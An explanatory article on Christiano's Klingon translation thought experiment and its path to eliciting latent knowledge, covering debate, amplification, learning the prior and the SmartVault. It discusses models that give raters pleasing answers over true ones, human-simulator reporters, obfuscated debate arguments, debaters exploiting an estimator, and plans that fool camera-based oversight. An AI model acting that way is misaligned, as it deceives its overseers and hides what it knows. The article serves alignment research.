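# Paul Christiano's unsupervised translation problem in AI alignment

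## The problem and why Christiano posed it

The unsupervised translation problem is a thought experiment about how to train an AI system to tell people what it knows. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, published it as a short blog post on 30 September 2020. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend. In machine learning, "unsupervised" means training without examples of the right answer, which here would be sentences paired with their translations. Christiano offered only what he called a "vague hope" of a solution, a helper model that explains phrases to a human. The question behind the problem later grew into a line of research called eliciting latent knowledge.

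In the post, Christiano imagines that people have plenty of text in English and in an alien language, which he calls Klingon after the language in *Star Trek*. None of the Klingon text comes with an English translation, and nobody speaks both languages. He then imagines training GPT, OpenAI's language model, on a mixture of the two until it can continue a Klingon story as competently as an English one. In some sense the model has what a translator needs, and it ought to be able to express an idea from one language in the other. But translation systems ordinarily learn from matched sentences or from the corrections of bilingual people, and without either, nobody knows which translations to reward.

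A language model acquires its knowledge by learning to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. If w is the word that actually follows, training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce −log p(w | the preceding words), which is near zero when the model gave w a high probability and large when it gave w a low one. The model can pick up geography and human motives without being taught them directly, because they improve its predictions. Some geography helps with "The capital of France is", and the word after "the murderer was" in a detective novel may depend on the whole plot. The model therefore accumulates a great deal of knowledge that no one asked for, in a form that no one can simply read off. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large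 language model* (2025) that models learn their own strategies in training and that these "arrive inscrutable" to the developers.

Developers turn such a predictor into something that answers questions by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen material. In the simplest version, the model learns to imitate good answers that people have written. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's own answers, and training makes its answers more like the ones they rate higher. Both methods need someone who can recognise a good answer.

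### What would count as success

Some Klingon concepts will have no English equivalent, and the model will often be unsure, so Christiano asks it to "try its best" with whatever understanding it has rather than translate word for word. A good answer might explain that a phrase is an idiom for great uncertainty, or that a term names a small animal familiar to most Klingon speakers, perhaps something like a frog.

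Suppose a model is translating the invented sentence *torg veshka mal duren*. Internally, the model links *torg* with a small marsh animal and the whole phrase with people who sense trouble coming, though the second link is only likely. An honest translation would be: "Literally, the *torg* went quiet before the rain. A *torg* is a small animal, possibly like a frog. I think the phrase is a saying about someone who expects trouble, but I'm not sure." A plausible translation would be "The frog fell silent before the storm." This is shorter and prettier, and an English speaker who knows no Klingon might well prefer it. It might even be right. But it is worded to look good to the reader, and it omits the model's doubts and its better guess that the phrase is a saying about someone who expects trouble.

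So the test depends on what the model itself knows. A weak model can pass even when its guess is mistaken, as long as it reports it as a guess. A strong model fails if it hides a doubt. This is why the problem concerns what Christiano calls intent alignment, which he explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) as an AI system trying to do what its user wants. The term doesn't cover how competent the system is or how much harm it could cause.

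The post's title originally called unsupervised translation "a safety problem", which caused some confusion on this point. A reader objected that this made bad translation sound dangerous, when the point was that translation involves difficulties parallel to those that make more general AI dangerous. Christiano agreed and changed the phrase to "an (intent) alignment problem". He had at first considered plain "alignment problem", but in translation "aligning" two texts already means matching up their sentences. As another commenter pointed out, not every intent alignment problem involves existential risk, and the Klingon case plainly doesn't.

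### Inaccessible information

Earlier in 2020, Christiano had described the general difficulty in an essay, "Inaccessible information". It defines two ways information can become accessible to the people who train a model.

Some information is accessible because people can check it. They can check a prediction of what Alice will say next by waiting for her to speak, and a prediction of what she would do under other conditions by creating those conditions in an experiment. Other information is accessible by transfer, which happens when the simplest model that answers checkable questions correctly also answers some other questions correctly. For instance, a model trained to predict the next minute, hour and day might also predict the next year because it has learned the underlying physics. Christiano finds this sort of transfer "dicey" and does not commit himself on whether long-range forecasts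 are accessible. Formally, accessible information is the smallest set closed under checking and transfer, and everything outside it is inaccessible.

A commenter asked why transfer should count, given that the simplest model might produce falsehoods wherever nobody can check. Christiano replied that only correct transfer counts, so a model that gives Neptune's weight as 100 kg has not made Neptune's weight accessible. This fixes the definition but helps trainers less, because, as the commenter pointed out, they may be unable to tell correct transfer from incorrect transfer.

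Christiano's main example of information that neither route reaches is what Alice is thinking. A model that predicts her words well probably represents her thoughts, because her thoughts explain her words. But it can predict her words without describing her thoughts in English. Describing them requires additional machinery, a "last mile" between the model's internal representation and a readable report. The Klingon case has the same structure. The next Klingon word is accessible because the text shows what it is, but the model can use the meaning of a Klingon sentence to predict that word without ever stating the meaning.

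An obvious remedy is to train the model on the inaccessible questions too, rewarding answers that are plausible and consistent with one another. This rules out a model that can handle only checkable questions, because such a model will not spontaneously give coherent answers to the others. Christiano worries about a model that follows what he calls the instrumental policy. For every question x, it outputs the answer y that minimizes L(x, y), the penalty that the training process assigns to that answer. When asked whether Alice is happy, it in effect works out which answer its trainer would rate highest.

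If the model can predict L well, honesty cannot outscore this policy in training. The instrumental policy gives the true answer whenever that scores best, so it also passes every check on questions that people can verify, and it outscores an honest model when the truth looks slightly wrong to people. It may also be easier to learn, since it only has to substitute one question for another, whereas an honest reporter has to learn to turn what the model knows into answers. The argument applies less to weak models, which predict their trainers' reactions badly. Christiano expects it to apply by the time models reach roughly human level, but he presents it as reasoning about which solution training is likely to find, and leaves open what a fine-tuned model would learn.

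### Why translation stands for a larger problem

The Klingon model links a phrase to a meaning because a very complex hypothesis about Klingon fitted the data, and no shorter argument exists for anyone to inspect. Scientific theories are also justified by their predictions, but they are usually simple enough to write down. Christiano compares the model's knowledge to intuition. For example, a programmer who senses that some code will be hard to maintain may have little evidence to offer except a good record with such hunches.

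He then gives a business version of the same situation. A model predicts, from intuitions that nobody can examine, that a certain plan will make a lot of money. If the user refuses to act on such intuitions, competitors who do act on them may pull ahead. If the user accepts, the only oversight left is checking the results. This raises a much older worry in AI safety, that systems judged purely on measured outcomes tend to change the world in ways the measurements miss, and to corrupt the measurements themselves. "Inaccessible information" illustrates the point with a company that makes every decision by running trials on easily checked metrics. The company would sacrifice whatever it could not measure, including the maintainability of its code, its customers' goodwill and its relationship with regulators.

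Better-informed raters would help for a while. GPT in 2020 already had knowledge that any given contractor lacked, but most of it came from people OpenAI could in principle have hired. Christiano expected later models to generate their own knowledge by searching over plans in realistic environments or by writing code and learning what works. No human would have that knowledge, so OpenAI could not hire raters who did. The Klingon case recreates this limitation by ruling out bilingual speakers.

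An asymmetry also makes Christiano more worried than he would be about a missed opportunity alone. For people to use AI to flourish, they need access to one particular thing, how well their situation is really going, whereas a system with some other long-term goal could be dangerous if any goal that rewards gaining influence is accessible. How much this matters depends on whether anyone would build such a system, on purpose or by accident, which Christiano treats as a separate debate.

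### Is the translation in the model at all?

All this assumes that the model has learned how English and Klingon correspond. It might instead be fluent in both the way two separate models would be, with nothing connecting the languages. Fine-tuning would then have no ability to translate to bring out. Christiano put "knows" in quotation marks. Research since 2020 gives a fairly detailed idea of how far the assumption holds.

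There is good evidence that models do connect the languages they learn. Anthropic found that Claude uses some of the same features for English, French and Chinese. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) varied the proportions of languages in the training text and found that shared representations form even when no language dominates.

Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case that translation itself uses such features in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, presented at the EMNLP conference in October. They argue that a model maps the source sentence into a common space of meanings and produces the target sentence from that space. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. For the language model Llama-3.1-8B, two numbers per language, one for translating out of it and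 one for translating into it, accounted for 93% of the variation in scores across language pairs, which leaves little to be explained by skills specific to a pair.

Their experiment with Xhosa, a southern African language, comes closest to the Klingon case. Further training on ordinary text, mostly Xhosa with no translations, raised Llama's Xhosa-to-English score from 16.8 to 24.8. Training on matched Xhosa and English sentences instead raised it to 24.9. In a smaller model, ordinary text recovered 73% of the gain from matched sentences. But both models could already translate some Xhosa, and Brinton and colleagues say the shared features may have needed translated text to form.

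Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, avoid most of that difficulty by using models each trained on a single language. They gave pairs of these models sentences with the same meaning and measured the similarity of their internal patterns on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity averaged 0.78, against 0.17 when they scrambled the pairing. Rotating one model's internal states was enough to find the matching sentence in the other model 89% of the time. The rotated states also carried factual information. When Zhou and colleagues took an English model's state for one country, rotated it, and inserted it into a German model completing a sentence about another country's capital, the probability of the first country's capital rose in 85% of cases.

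So separately learned languages can end up with similar internal maps. But the researchers needed several thousand translated sentences to find the rotation, and none are available in the Klingon case. The match was also weaker for more distant languages, falling from 0.82 for English and German to 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic, and an alien language would presumably be even more distant.

The rival explanation is that models learned to translate from translations in their training data. Nobody had deliberately given Google's PaLM translation examples, but *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) reports more than 30 million translated sentence pairs in its training data, covering all 44 languages the study looked for. PaLM's ability to translate is therefore no evidence about a model in the Klingon situation.

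Controlled training runs show how much such text can matter. In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) trained models of 1.1 billion parameters on mainly English text with some Chinese and Indonesian. The model that received the additional languages as separate texts scored below 10 BLEU in every direction. Two other models were trained on the same translated sentences, one with each sentence next to its translation and the other with them scattered. With five examples in the prompt, the first scored 33.7 from Indonesian to English and the second scored 13.9. Another model, trained at the end on English-to-Chinese pairs only, scored 28.5 in that direction and 0.01 in reverse, which is hard to reconcile with a simple picture of reading into and out of a common store. However, these models were trained on so little Chinese and Indonesian that they were hardly fluent, whereas Christiano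 assumes a fluent model.

In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested conditions closer to Christiano's. They trained models of 1.35 billion parameters on equal amounts of English and one other European language, then repeated the training without the roughly 2% of documents that mixed the two. The average translation score (BLEU) fell from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the documents that contain translations raised it to 20.2, while restoring only those that switch between languages without translating raised it to 12.4. Performance on tests of understanding and reasoning barely changed.

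The models mainly lost detail. Their German usually kept who did what, but dropped words such as "immediately" and turned a man's "kids" into his "family". Internal measurements fit this. In the middle of the network, the state for a sentence was still closest to that of its translation 92.5% of the time, down from 93.7%, but for single words the figure fell from 68.7% to 55.1%.

The studies suggest that separate texts in each language are enough for a rough common map of sentence meanings, and that translated text supplies much of the finer correspondence between words. A model in the Klingon case would then convey the gist of many sentences but be vague about particular terms, so Christiano's example of a frog-like animal reflects a realistic level of precision. Larger models may depend less on translated text. Briakou and colleagues found that removing translated pairs lowered the scores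 of 1-billion-parameter models by 7.4 BLEU when translating from well-resourced languages into English, while the typical loss at 8 billion parameters was 2 to 3 points. This is weak evidence of a trend, because it covers only two model sizes, both small by current standards.

Even when a model has the relevant knowledge, its output may not reflect it. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a model on nine languages without deliberately adding translations, and saved 200 snapshots during training. Early in training, the model mostly copied words from the prompt when asked to translate. They then combined the middle layers of early snapshots with the outer layers of the finished model. Middle layers from halfway through training already supported 90% of the final accuracy at translating single words, well before the model's own answers reflected it.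 The models that Shao and colleagues trained without mixed-language documents showed a cruder version of this gap. When asked for German, they produced it less than half the time and mostly repeated the English, even though their prompts included five correct translations as examples, which no one could supply for Klingon.

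## Why the usual training signals do not reward honest translation

Even if the model has a usable map between English and Klingon, trainers still need a signal that scores an honest translation above a merely plausible one. Several methods already existed in 2020, including one designed for languages with no matched texts.

### Unsupervised machine translation

Christiano's post cites work by Guillaume Lample and colleagues at Facebook as an example of this method. In *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (2017), Lample, Conneau and colleagues start with a rough word-for-word dictionary, which a program infers from the two separate bodies of text, and then train a network on two exercises.

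In denoising, a program takes a real sentence, deletes about a tenth of the words and slightly shuffles the rest, and the network has to rebuild the original. Without the damage, the network could copy each word and learn nothing about the language. In back-translation, the current system translates a real English sentence into Klingon, probably badly, and the network has to recover the English from the result. It does the same in the other direction. The target is always a sentence that someone wrote, so the network learns to produce fluent text from clumsy input, and each improved version supplies better input for the next round. A second network learns to identify the input language from the translator's internal state, and the translator is penalized when that network succeeds. This pushes the translator to represent both languages in the same way.

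This worked surprisingly well. Between English and French, the system scored 32.8 BLEU on image captions and 15.1 on WMT, a standard translation test. The WMT score matched that of a similar system trained on 100,000 translated sentence pairs. *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2018) reports significantly better results by combining careful initialization, denoising and back-translation.

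But these exercises reward fluent output from which the original can be recovered, and a wrong translation can be both fluent and recoverable. If *torg* means "frog", a system that always translates it as "toad", and translates "toad" back as *torg*, will still recover every original sentence. The only evidence against "toad" is that English writers say slightly different things about toads and frogs.

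Christiano saw three problems with existing methods. As far as he knew, they couldn't produce a model that describes its uncertainty or explains a difficult expression to a reader. He also saw no real reason to expect them to use everything the model understands, and he thought that in practice they were impressive but lagged behind that understanding. Finally, they were specific to translation, and he wanted a method that would also work on harder problems.

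A commenter suggested training a translator using the probabilities a language model assigns to its output. The translator would be given an English text whose opening already has a Klingon translation. It would continue the Klingon, and the penalty would be higher the less probable the model rated the result. The commenter thought this might work even if the translator began by producing gibberish, but didn't offer it as a way to make a system explain itself. A more basic flaw is that the penalty never compares the Klingon with the English, so a translator that ignores the English and writes the most predictable Klingon will score best.

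Another suggestion was to skip training and have the model complete a sentence such as "The researchers analysed this Klingon phrase and concluded that it roughly means". Christiano replied that a smart model would give the correct translation only if that translation was reasonably likely to appear in English text. At best, the user would get a prediction of what human researchers would conclude, and the model may know much more than that.

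The best argument for learning translation from plausibility comes from research on animal communication. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, imagine a mermaid fluent in English and in the language of sperm whales. The correct translation is whatever she would say, which for some passages might only be "(something about echolocation)". The learner has a collection of whale texts x₁, …, xₘ and a prior ρ, which here means a score for how plausible an English text is as a translation of something a whale might say. A language model given a description of whales could supply that score. From a set of candidate translators, the learner picks the f that minimises

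Σ log(1/ρ(f(xᵢ))).

In other words, it picks the translator whose translations are most plausible as a whole.

Their example shows why this might find the truth. In two sentences that both mention the reef, a whale says it has just come back from there and that there were a lot of sea turtles. GPT-3 gave the correct translation a probability of about 10⁻²². Changing "reef" to "ocean basin" in just the first sentence lowered this to 10⁻²⁶, because the two sentences no longer fitted together. Changing it in both raised the probability to about 10⁻²⁵, still a thousand times lower than for the correct translation, presumably because turtles don't live in ocean basins. A translator could change the turtles as well, but each change adds another chance that something won't fit.

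Goldwasser and colleagues prove error bounds for two simplified kinds of language. In one, every sentence states a single fact, such as which animal eats which. Suppose English has n animals with an average of d facts each, the whale language has r animals, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the facts in the two languages agree. After m sentences, the share of mistranslated sentences is at most of the order of

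log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m).

More text shrinks only the second term. The first term represents ambiguity that remains no matter how much text there is. It shrinks as the language expresses more facts about each animal, so a richer language is easier to translate.

The other kind of language has no assumed structure. The two languages have in common only that a fraction α of possible texts, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", are nonsense and appear in neither. The error is then on the order of log|Θ| / (α min(m, |T|)), where |Θ| is the number of candidate translators and |T| is roughly the number of different texts in the source language. Tests on small artificial languages supported both results.

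Judging a fixed translation rule across many sentences is a much more demanding standard than asking whether one translation sounds right. Someone reading only "The frog fell silent before the storm" has nothing to compare it with. Over a million sentences, a rule that wrongly translated *torg* as "frog" would produce sentences in which frogs do things that real frogs don't do.

However, the protection depends on the rule being simple. log|Θ| is the number of bits needed to specify a translator, and once it approaches α times the amount of text, the bound no longer excludes anything. A large language model can adapt each answer to its context, so it could keep a false story consistent for a long time. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that good translators can be far smaller than language models, because a translator doesn't need to know facts such as that calves nurse from their mothers.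 They cite a translator with 5 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. But explaining an idiom may require the kind of background knowledge that a small translator leaves out.

The theory also assumes that the correct translator is among the candidates, and it ignores how much computation is needed to find it. It scores a translator only on whether its translations are right, with no credit for indicating how confident it is. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

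A more recent test, *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025), used languages invented by AI agents. One agent looks at a photograph and sends a six-symbol message, which another agent uses to pick that photograph out of ten. The researchers trained a translator on these messages and on English captions, without telling it which captions matched which messages. Its translations scored between 6.1 and 9.2 BLEU depending on the game, against 0.07 for random messages. They usually captured the main object but lost the details. The conditions were also easier than in the Klingon case, since the messages and captions described the same kind of photographs, and the researchers could use the captions to check the results.

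### Human ratings

RLHF breaks down sooner. A rater who knows no Klingon can judge the English of two explanations and notice contradictions, but can't compare either explanation with the Klingon sentence. Training therefore favours plausible translations and doesn't rule out the instrumental policy.

Asking raters to reward expressions of doubt wouldn't help much. They can see the words "I'm not sure", but not whether the model is unsure. A model could learn how much hedging raters like without learning to hedge when it is unsure.

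In a later forum discussion, a commenter suggested that RLHF on a language pair such as English and Chinese, where raters can check the answers, might teach a model to mention its uncertainty in other languages too, although good prompting might achieve the same. This could well work in ordinary cases, but for Klingon it relies on the kind of transfer that Christiano called dicey. A model that is honest in every language would receive the same scores on Chinese as one that is honest only where raters can check.

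### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 to help a judge who can't check a whole answer. Suppose one model has written a large change to a program, and another says that a particular function returns the wrong value. They narrow the dispute to a library that the function uses, and then to which version of that library is installed. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

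Christiano gives the meaning of the Klingon word *qapla* as an example of a dispute that doesn't narrow in this way. One debater says it means "great success" and the other says "minor success". Both can quote passages containing the word, but each passage is only weak evidence. Suppose there are 200 independent uses, each 1.05 times as likely if the word means "great success". Together they favour that reading by 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000 to 1. But a judge who starts at even odds should be only 51% confident in that reading after one passage and 62% after ten. In real text some uses would also point the other way, and the dishonest debater would quote those.

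The judge can't tell how great a success a passage describes without understanding the other words in it, and the debaters may disagree about those as well. One misunderstood word could also distort many passages in the same direction, so the 200 uses would no longer be independent. The honest debater may not know what evidence to cite. Christiano points out that someone who can translate Spanish doesn't remember all the documents from which they learned what a word means. A search tool could find the passages, but the debater would still have to explain how much each one counts.

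One commenter proposed having each debater write an entire English–Klingon dictionary. The judge would pick a random Klingon passage and decide which dictionary helped more in understanding it. This uses evidence from the whole language, but the commenter acknowledged that a debater might manipulate the judge. Christiano thought that repeatedly producing whole dictionaries would take too many resources, and that a dictionary leaves out most of what a translator knows. He preferred a model that answers questions about meaning, trained alongside the language model and judged by whether it helps someone predict the next word. He said these changes would turn the proposal into his own helper model.

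Debate can fail even when a dispute does break into smaller parts. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano found from debates between people in front of human judges that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument.

For example, a computer can quickly establish that a large number is not prime, but finding its factors may be infeasible. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges and say that none contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a related difficulty where a computation may be short in a form an AI can judge but far too long to write out in a form a human can judge. A language model's understanding of the word *qapla* plausibly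 depends on a computation of this kind.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the error. A prover splits its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then chooses a subclaim to split further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error. Each round before the last measures that error against the estimator's new probabilities, and the last measures it against a human's judgement. In the prime number example, the estimator can give each of the q ranges a 1/q chance of containing a factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't point to a badly wrong probability and earns very little.

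Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can hold down a dishonest prover's average reward in this way without using much more computation than the prover. For an honest prover to be sure of winning, it must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and the argument must be stable. Stability means that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small ρ. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. This definition comes from a July 2026 revision that fixed an error in the main theorem.

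Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't discuss translation, but their conditions suggest roughly how the *qapla* debate would go. Stability may be less of a problem than it first appears. If all 200 uses favour "great success", 101 of them would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is about 2. If the same 17,000-to-1 evidence came from 2,000 uses split 1,100 to 900, errors in 101 of the 1,100 would be enough, and ρ would be about 11. These figures treat all the uses as one group, but the computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round. In practice, the prover would therefore have to nest small groups within larger ones, and every group would have to be stable.

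The other requirements look much harder to meet. A model may have a good overall sense of *qapla* without knowing what each passage contributes to it. The debate also has to end in claims a human can judge, but here it ends in claims such as "this passage fits a great success slightly better than a minor one". Someone who knows no Klingon can't judge that, and even if they knew what the other words meant, they would struggle to tell 51% from 49%. The estimator could still guard against false arguments, but an honest translator wouldn't be guaranteed to win. A commenter on the paper's announcement said more generally that models may know things they can't support with any argument a human could understand.

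Some early evidence also suggests that the protocol is hard to train. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used it with Llama models of 1 billion parameters on questions about long passages, with larger models standing in for the human judge. The debaters did not learn truthful reasoning. They exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou argue that the models' small size does not fully explain this failure. Still, results from such small models are weak evidence of how stronger ones would do, and Guan and Hou also replaced the estimator's reward with a direct measure of its accuracy.

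### Iterated amplification

Beth Barnes, who worked on debate with Christiano at OpenAI, said on the AXRP podcast that debate is closely related to iterated amplification. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the current model and combines their answers. The next model learns to give the combined answer directly, and the process repeats with that model.

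For the Klingon sentence, the person might ask one copy what *torg* means, another how the grammar works and a third whether the phrase is an idiom. The first copy might split its question again by collecting passages that contain *torg* and asking what each describes. But those passages are in Klingon, so the same questions come up about all the other words. Comparing an enormous number of passages, as people do when they decipher an ancient script, could perhaps answer them. The process would then be reconstructing, in steps a human can follow, what the language model already learned in training. This would take a great deal of computation, and the result might still be worse than the model's own intuition, which is not limited to such steps.

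In "Inaccessible information", Christiano doubted that amplification or debate could be enough on its own. He expected them to eventually encounter knowledge that amplification never produces and the next model therefore never learns. He still considered amplification the best concrete strategy to scale up, because it addresses other gaps between people and the models they train, such as speed and experience. When a commenter asked whether he had become more pessimistic about amplification, he said he was trying to identify its hard cases.

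Christiano objected that the right translation might be unlikely to appear in English text. In response, another commenter suggested a loop inspired by amplification. Each round would add newly possible translations to the English training text, and the next model would use them to translate more. This could build on correct early translations, but nothing in the loop checks the additions. Back-translation uses the model's own output only as input and trains the model to produce text written by people. This loop would instead train each model to produce earlier models' translations, so if the first round translated *torg* as "toad", later models would be more likely to do the same.

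## The helper model and the step to eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano's own proposal gets around the lack of a bilingual judge by testing explanations against something people can check, the next Klingon word.

The helper-model approach has four steps. While GPT trains on Klingon text, developers train a second model, the helper, to explain phrases and supply other useful background. They then ask a person to predict the next word of a Klingon text after consulting the helper. They adjust the helper to improve the person's predictions. Finally, a person uses the same helper to judge proposed English translations, and developers use these judgements to train a translator by reinforcement learning.

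Suppose a *torg* is a small marsh animal, and a text about one could continue with the Klingon word for "marsh" or the one for "oven". The person will favour "marsh" if the helper describes a *torg* correctly, but will favour "oven", and usually be wrong, if the helper describes it as a kind of bread.

### Learning the prior

The helper is a special case of an idea that Christiano called "learning the prior". A prior is a judgement of how likely a hypothesis is before seeing the data. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains a simplified version using photographs of dogs.

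Every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, but some of the huskies in the unlabelled ones are on grass. A neural network might learn that huskies are big, fluffy and wolf-like, or that any picture with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit the labelled photographs equally well, but the second fails when a husky is on grass. Someone who has never heard of huskies would still think the word far more likely to mean a type of dog than a type of background. The scheme uses this human judgement to choose between such rules.

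In general, let z be a body of background knowledge, and let each xᵢ be a question whose answer yᵢ is known. The aim is to find the z that maximises

log P_human(z) + Σ log P_human(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

The first term measures how likely a person thinks z is before seeing the data. The sum measures how well a person predicts the answers assuming z. In the Klingon case, z could be a glossary with notes on grammar and idioms, xᵢ the text so far, and yᵢ the next word.

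The formula comes from Bayes' rule, under which the probability of z after seeing the data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the data. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The formula assumes that once z is fixed, the other answers don't help predict yᵢ. The advantage, as Rohin Shah explains in the Alignment Newsletter, is that nobody has to read the whole dataset. A person can judge one z, or make one prediction, at a time. Neural networks then learn to imitate these judgements so that a search can evaluate far more candidates than people could.

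People then use the best z to answer questions whose answers are unknown, and another network learns to imitate them. Each network works only on the kind of question it was trained on. Human reasoning applies what was learned from the checkable questions to the uncheckable ones. This is meant to replace the transfer by a network that Christiano had called dicey.

A reader of the newsletter objected that choosing the single best z is not the same as weighing all the possibilities, and tends to overfit the data. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022), Barnes has said that Christiano always intended z to represent a range of hypotheses with their probabilities, rather than a single best guess. The notes add that it is hard to see how the concrete versions would do this.

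The difference matters because an honest translation includes the model's uncertainty. A glossary could list *torg* as "frog" with 60% probability and "toad" with 40%. If those are the right odds given the evidence, and the person applies them properly, this entry should on average predict new text better than one that lists only "frog". This would give the helper an incentive to report uncertainty accurately, which human ratings could not provide.

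### When the helper dictates the answer

One reader of the Klingon post asked what would stop the helper from giving spurious explanations. If the text is a list of fruit and the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple", the helper could tell the person the word, or say that the text is discussing a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. Either would produce a correct prediction without explaining anything in the text so far.

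An invented example shows how much a helper can gain by dictating predictions. Over 1,000 words of Klingon, people using an honest glossary give the correct next word an average log probability of −2.0 (about 14%). The glossary's log prior is −100, so its total score is −2,100. A second helper tells people which words are likely to come next. People who copy its predictions average −1.5 (about 22%), for a score of −1,500 before the prior is added.

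The dictating helper therefore wins unless its log prior is below −600, which would require people to consider it at least e⁵⁰⁰ (about 10²¹⁷) times less likely than the glossary. With 10,000 words, the cutoff falls to −5,100, and each further word lowers it by 0.5.

Christiano anticipated this, warning that unless the prior was right, the helper could be another copy of the Klingon language model. He said he had no credible way to represent a prior over such complex programs. Penalizing longer programs would only postpone the problem. A copy with a billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, would add a penalty of about 11 billion on the same logarithmic scale. An advantage of 0.5 per word would offset that penalty after 22 billion words, far less text than large language models now train on.

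Asking people whether the helper's statements are true is also not enough, because a statement like "The next word is probably *duren*" could be accurate without explaining anything about the language. The prior has to favour helpers that explain the language over those that only predict it.

In reply to another comment, Christiano suggested that a crude prior might be enough for translation. It would favor a helper that mostly explains what terms mean, without strong assumptions about which meanings are plausible. He agreed that his post had been a little too pessimistic about this case.

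A rule of this kind could exclude outright dictation, but the spiky fruit example is harder to exclude because it sounds like an explanation. One remedy would be to require the helper to give each word a single entry and use it in every passage. The helper could not then use a common word's entry to hint at a different next word each time. Goldwasser and colleagues get the same protection by judging a fixed translation rule over many texts. With this restriction, however, the helper would be little more than the static dictionary that Christiano rejected, unable to explain how context changes a phrase's meaning.

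### Background knowledge too large to judge

The larger z grows, the harder it is to judge. Barnes doubts that text can efficiently convey everything a network has learned, and suggests that z could instead be a neural network with written labels on its parts. For example, a neuron might be labeled as a detector of dogs' ears. People could then use the network without following every calculation.

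But the labels could be wrong. If someone labelled the snow detector "husky detector", the network would do just as well on the training photographs. To reject that label, a person would have to notice that the detector responds to snow and ignores ears, tails and fur. The same could happen with a Klingon network whose dictating parts carry labels such as "frog" and "weather". Barnes leaves open what sort of labels would let people use all of a network's knowledge, or judge whether that knowledge was plausible.

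*Notes on Learning the Prior* raises a further difficulty with judging how probable z is. If the prior of z is the probability that everything in it is true, then a z made of 1,000 independent statements, each 99% likely, has a prior of only about 0.00004. Real statements are not independent, so a person would need to know how the truth of some affects the probability of others, but can consider only a few at once.

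Checking claims in pairs isn't enough to show that they can all be true together. For example, when a four-sided die is rolled, any two of the claims "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4" are true together a quarter of the time, and so are all three. If the last claim is instead "2 or 3", any two are still true together a quarter of the time, but all three never are. Similarly, a glossary could contain entries that seem compatible in pairs but cannot all be right.

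Christiano later moved towards the view that z would have to reflect the structure of the original network, in which case finding z would be much like interpreting that network directly. Barnes said in 2021 that they had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work, although impractical versions would do roughly the right thing.

### From Klingon to the SmartVault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the general problem without an alien language. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano had founded, published the report. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means training a model to report what it knows about things its trainers cannot observe.

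"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A model called the predictor takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage people would approve of. Many of these plans are too complicated for a person to follow. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and place a convincing picture in front of the camera.

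The predictor must somehow represent this trick, or it could not predict that the camera would keep showing a diamond. Developers therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple situations where people are confident of the answer, and hope that its answers stay honest in complicated ones.

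The desired reporter is called the direct translator. Suppose the predictor records what is at every point in space, while people think in terms of places such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and identifies which place they belong to. A different reporter, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted footage to infer what a person would conclude from them.

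As with the instrumental policy, honesty has no advantage in training. The honest reporter and the human simulator score the same if people label the simple situations correctly, and the human simulator scores better if people make mistakes. The two reporters give different answers when the footage would fool a person, but people cannot reliably label those situations.

| SmartVault | Klingon case |
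|---|---|
| Predictor | Language model |
| Future camera footage | Next Klingon word |
| Whether the diamond is there | What the sentence means |
| Reporter | Translator |
| Direct translator | Honest translator |
| Human simulator | Translator that gives plausible answers |

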